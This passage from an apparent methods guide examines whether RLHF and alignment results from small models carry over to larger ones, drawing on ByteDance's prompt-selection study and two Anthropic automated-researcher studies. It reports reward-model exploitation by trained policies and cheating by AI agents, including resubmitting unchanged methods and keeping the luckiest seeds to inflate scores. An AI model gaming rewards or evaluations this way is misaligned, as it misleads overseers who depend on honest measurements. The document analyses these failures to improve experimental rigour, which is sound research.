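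An experimenter can test a fitted ceiling by refitting the curve without the last quarter of the data. If the ceiling moves by more than it varies between repeated runs, it is safest to compare methods at equal compute and forecast no further than the next doubling. A straight line is limited in a different way because it has no ceiling. In the chess experiments, the estimated slopes shrank when stronger models had nearly mastered the easier puzzles.

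Shen and colleagues also found that models with more pretraining data improved faster during reinforcement learning, and they saw the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics. The learning curve of a small proxy model pretrained on less text than the target may therefore underestimate how fast the target will improve.

Both studies cover reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics and chess, with some programming in Meta's study. Both curves only rise, so they can't represent the decline that comes with overoptimising a learned reward. A team that trains on a learned reward can therefore use these curves only while an independent measure of quality is still rising.

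### Prompts chosen at 25 billion parameters

A decline of this kind prompted an experiment at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) added 5 million new training prompts to an existing set of 1 million and ran PPO on all of them. The extra prompts did not improve performance. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then slowly fell.

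The researchers traced the problem to the reward model, which compared each answer with a reference answer and gave 0.5 when the two were equally good. About 90 per cent of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the highest-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and had exploited the reward model. They adjusted the scores for differences between subjects, kept only the lowest-scoring 10 per cent of the new prompts, and added these to the original million prompts.

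They made this selection with a model of about 25 billion parameters and, to save compute, didn't repeat it for their model of about 150 billion. The reused prompts still raised the large model's overall score on the team's harder test set from 34.0 to 35.1. When the team also trained on coding and mathematics first, the score reached 35.4, a total gain of 1.4 points, compared with 1.2 points for the same combination on the smaller model. Human evaluators also scored the large model higher with the combined method, at 67.6 against 64.4 (p = 0.01).

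This evidence is useful because few published RLHF experiments reach this size and because the jump was sixfold, but it is quite narrow. Nobody selected prompts with the 150-billion-parameter model, so we can't tell how much better prompts selected with it would have been. The test sets were the company's own, and the team had picked its checkpoints on an easier version of the test that shared some prompts with the harder one.

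A plausible reason the selection carried over is that it removed prompts on which the reward model was easy to fool, and how easy it is to fool probably depends on the prompt and the reward model at least as much as on the policy. About 90 per cent of the larger model's answers to the new prompts also scored above 0.5. Anyone who wants to reuse a selection can make the same check before training by scoring a sample of the target model's answers.

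### Methods that AI agents found on small models

Two studies by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took small-scale screening much further by having AI agents invent and test the methods. In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 all work on how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weak one. The weak teacher was a Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen base model with 4 billion. On the main task, the teacher labelled which of two chat answers was better, and the student had to learn to judge such pairs from these unreliable labels.

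The score was the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right on 60 per cent of pairs and the student would reach 80 per cent with true labels, a student that reaches 79.4 per cent has recovered 0.97 of the 20-point gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best recovered 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. But the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some trained with many random seeds and kept whichever scored best. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set.

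The held-out tasks are therefore a better guide. The researchers tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming, where the student had to judge whether solutions were correct. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method recovered 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The other method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on programming. It relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

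The team then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. According to the summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had recovered 0.78 on the chat task. If their account is right, the method that recovered 0.97 may never have been tested on Sonnet 4.

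The method used the untrained model's own preference between two answers to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues attribute its failure to those preferences being too weak on the production data to correct much. They had asked the model only for a single letter, A or B, and think a richer question might have worked. A team using a method of this kind can measure the target model's preferences before any training, and so check with little effort whether they are strong enough.

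Testing only on small models can also lead researchers to discard good ideas. In this study, research directions that involved reinforcement learning, or learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed because the models weren't capable enough. Wen and colleagues suspect that some would work on stronger models.

### A later search on the production model itself

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 several tests at once. The agents' task was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. Many of the methods were forms of preference learning. On power-seeking, for example, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, mostly DPO.

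For each behaviour, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. Each benchmark was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that help on every benchmark. For example, a method that closes 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise.

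Chen and colleagues kept another benchmark secret from the agents, and the top method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on it. To test transfer to larger models, they chose whichever of the leading methods for each behaviour scored best on the secret benchmark and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held. Because they had used the secret benchmark to choose the method, they treat an automated audit called Petri as the real test. In Petri, one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversation. The methods also beat the untrained models in almost all of these audits, at both sizes.

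The check for lost ability was weak because it had too few test questions to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Scores on a test of exact instruction-following fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet the methods still passed. A team that relied on this check before moving to a larger model could carry over a sizeable side effect.

In the trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data and tested each on the Opus model itself. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

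| Test | Where the agents searched | Where the result comes from | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, new tasks | 4-billion-parameter student, chat preferences | Same models, mathematics and programming | 0.94 and 0.47 of the gap recovered |
| April, production | 4-billion-parameter student, chat preferences | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5 points, within the noise |
| August, larger models | Models of about 2 to 7 billion | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large | Gains held |
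| August, production | Early Claude Opus 4.8 | The same early Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 per cent of the gap closed |

The April test was the only attempt to move a method from small models to a production model, and it failed. The August run succeeded, but the agent searched at full size, so its 65 per cent result is no evidence that small experiments predict what works on a production model.

The studies also differ in too many ways to show why the August methods transferred to somewhat larger models. The agents in the August study had to satisfy several benchmarks instead of one, as Anthropic had recommended after the first study, but the increase in model size was also modest and the tasks were different.

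Some of the 65 per cent figure is probably luck, because it is the best result from more than 50 attempts, and the same audit was used both to choose the winner and to score it. Anthropic also describes the winning dataset as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison favours the small dataset, because the study measured only ten behaviours and left out others that matter in production, such as political bias.

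Both studies are Anthropic's own reports, and outsiders can't repeat the trials on Claude. They can repeat the searches on open models, since the company has published the code. In the second study, Chen and colleagues also found 39 cases of cheating by the agents in 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Fixing the number of runs helps keep people from doing the same.

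### Wording the final claim

The conclusion of a stepwise experiment should state the model sizes, model family and datasets used in training, and separate measurements from forecasts. For the August study, a fair conclusion is that methods found on models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Claiming that the methods scale to production models would go beyond the evidence, even though the paper also reports a successful trial on a production model.

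Suppose the second candidate loss in the plan above completes every step and gains 2 points at 32 billion parameters. The team can then claim that the loss beat DPO on the main dataset in this model family from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with equal tuning at the three smaller sizes. The team used the held-out dataset only at 2 billion parameters, so it has to state that size when it reports the held-out result. It should also give the interval around the 2-point gain, about 0.5 to 3.5, which includes gains too small to justify switching.

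If the money runs out after the 8-billion step, the results support a more limited claim: the gain grew from 1 point to 2 between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, and a straight line on a log scale of model size puts it at 2.5 points at 32 billion, which is untested.
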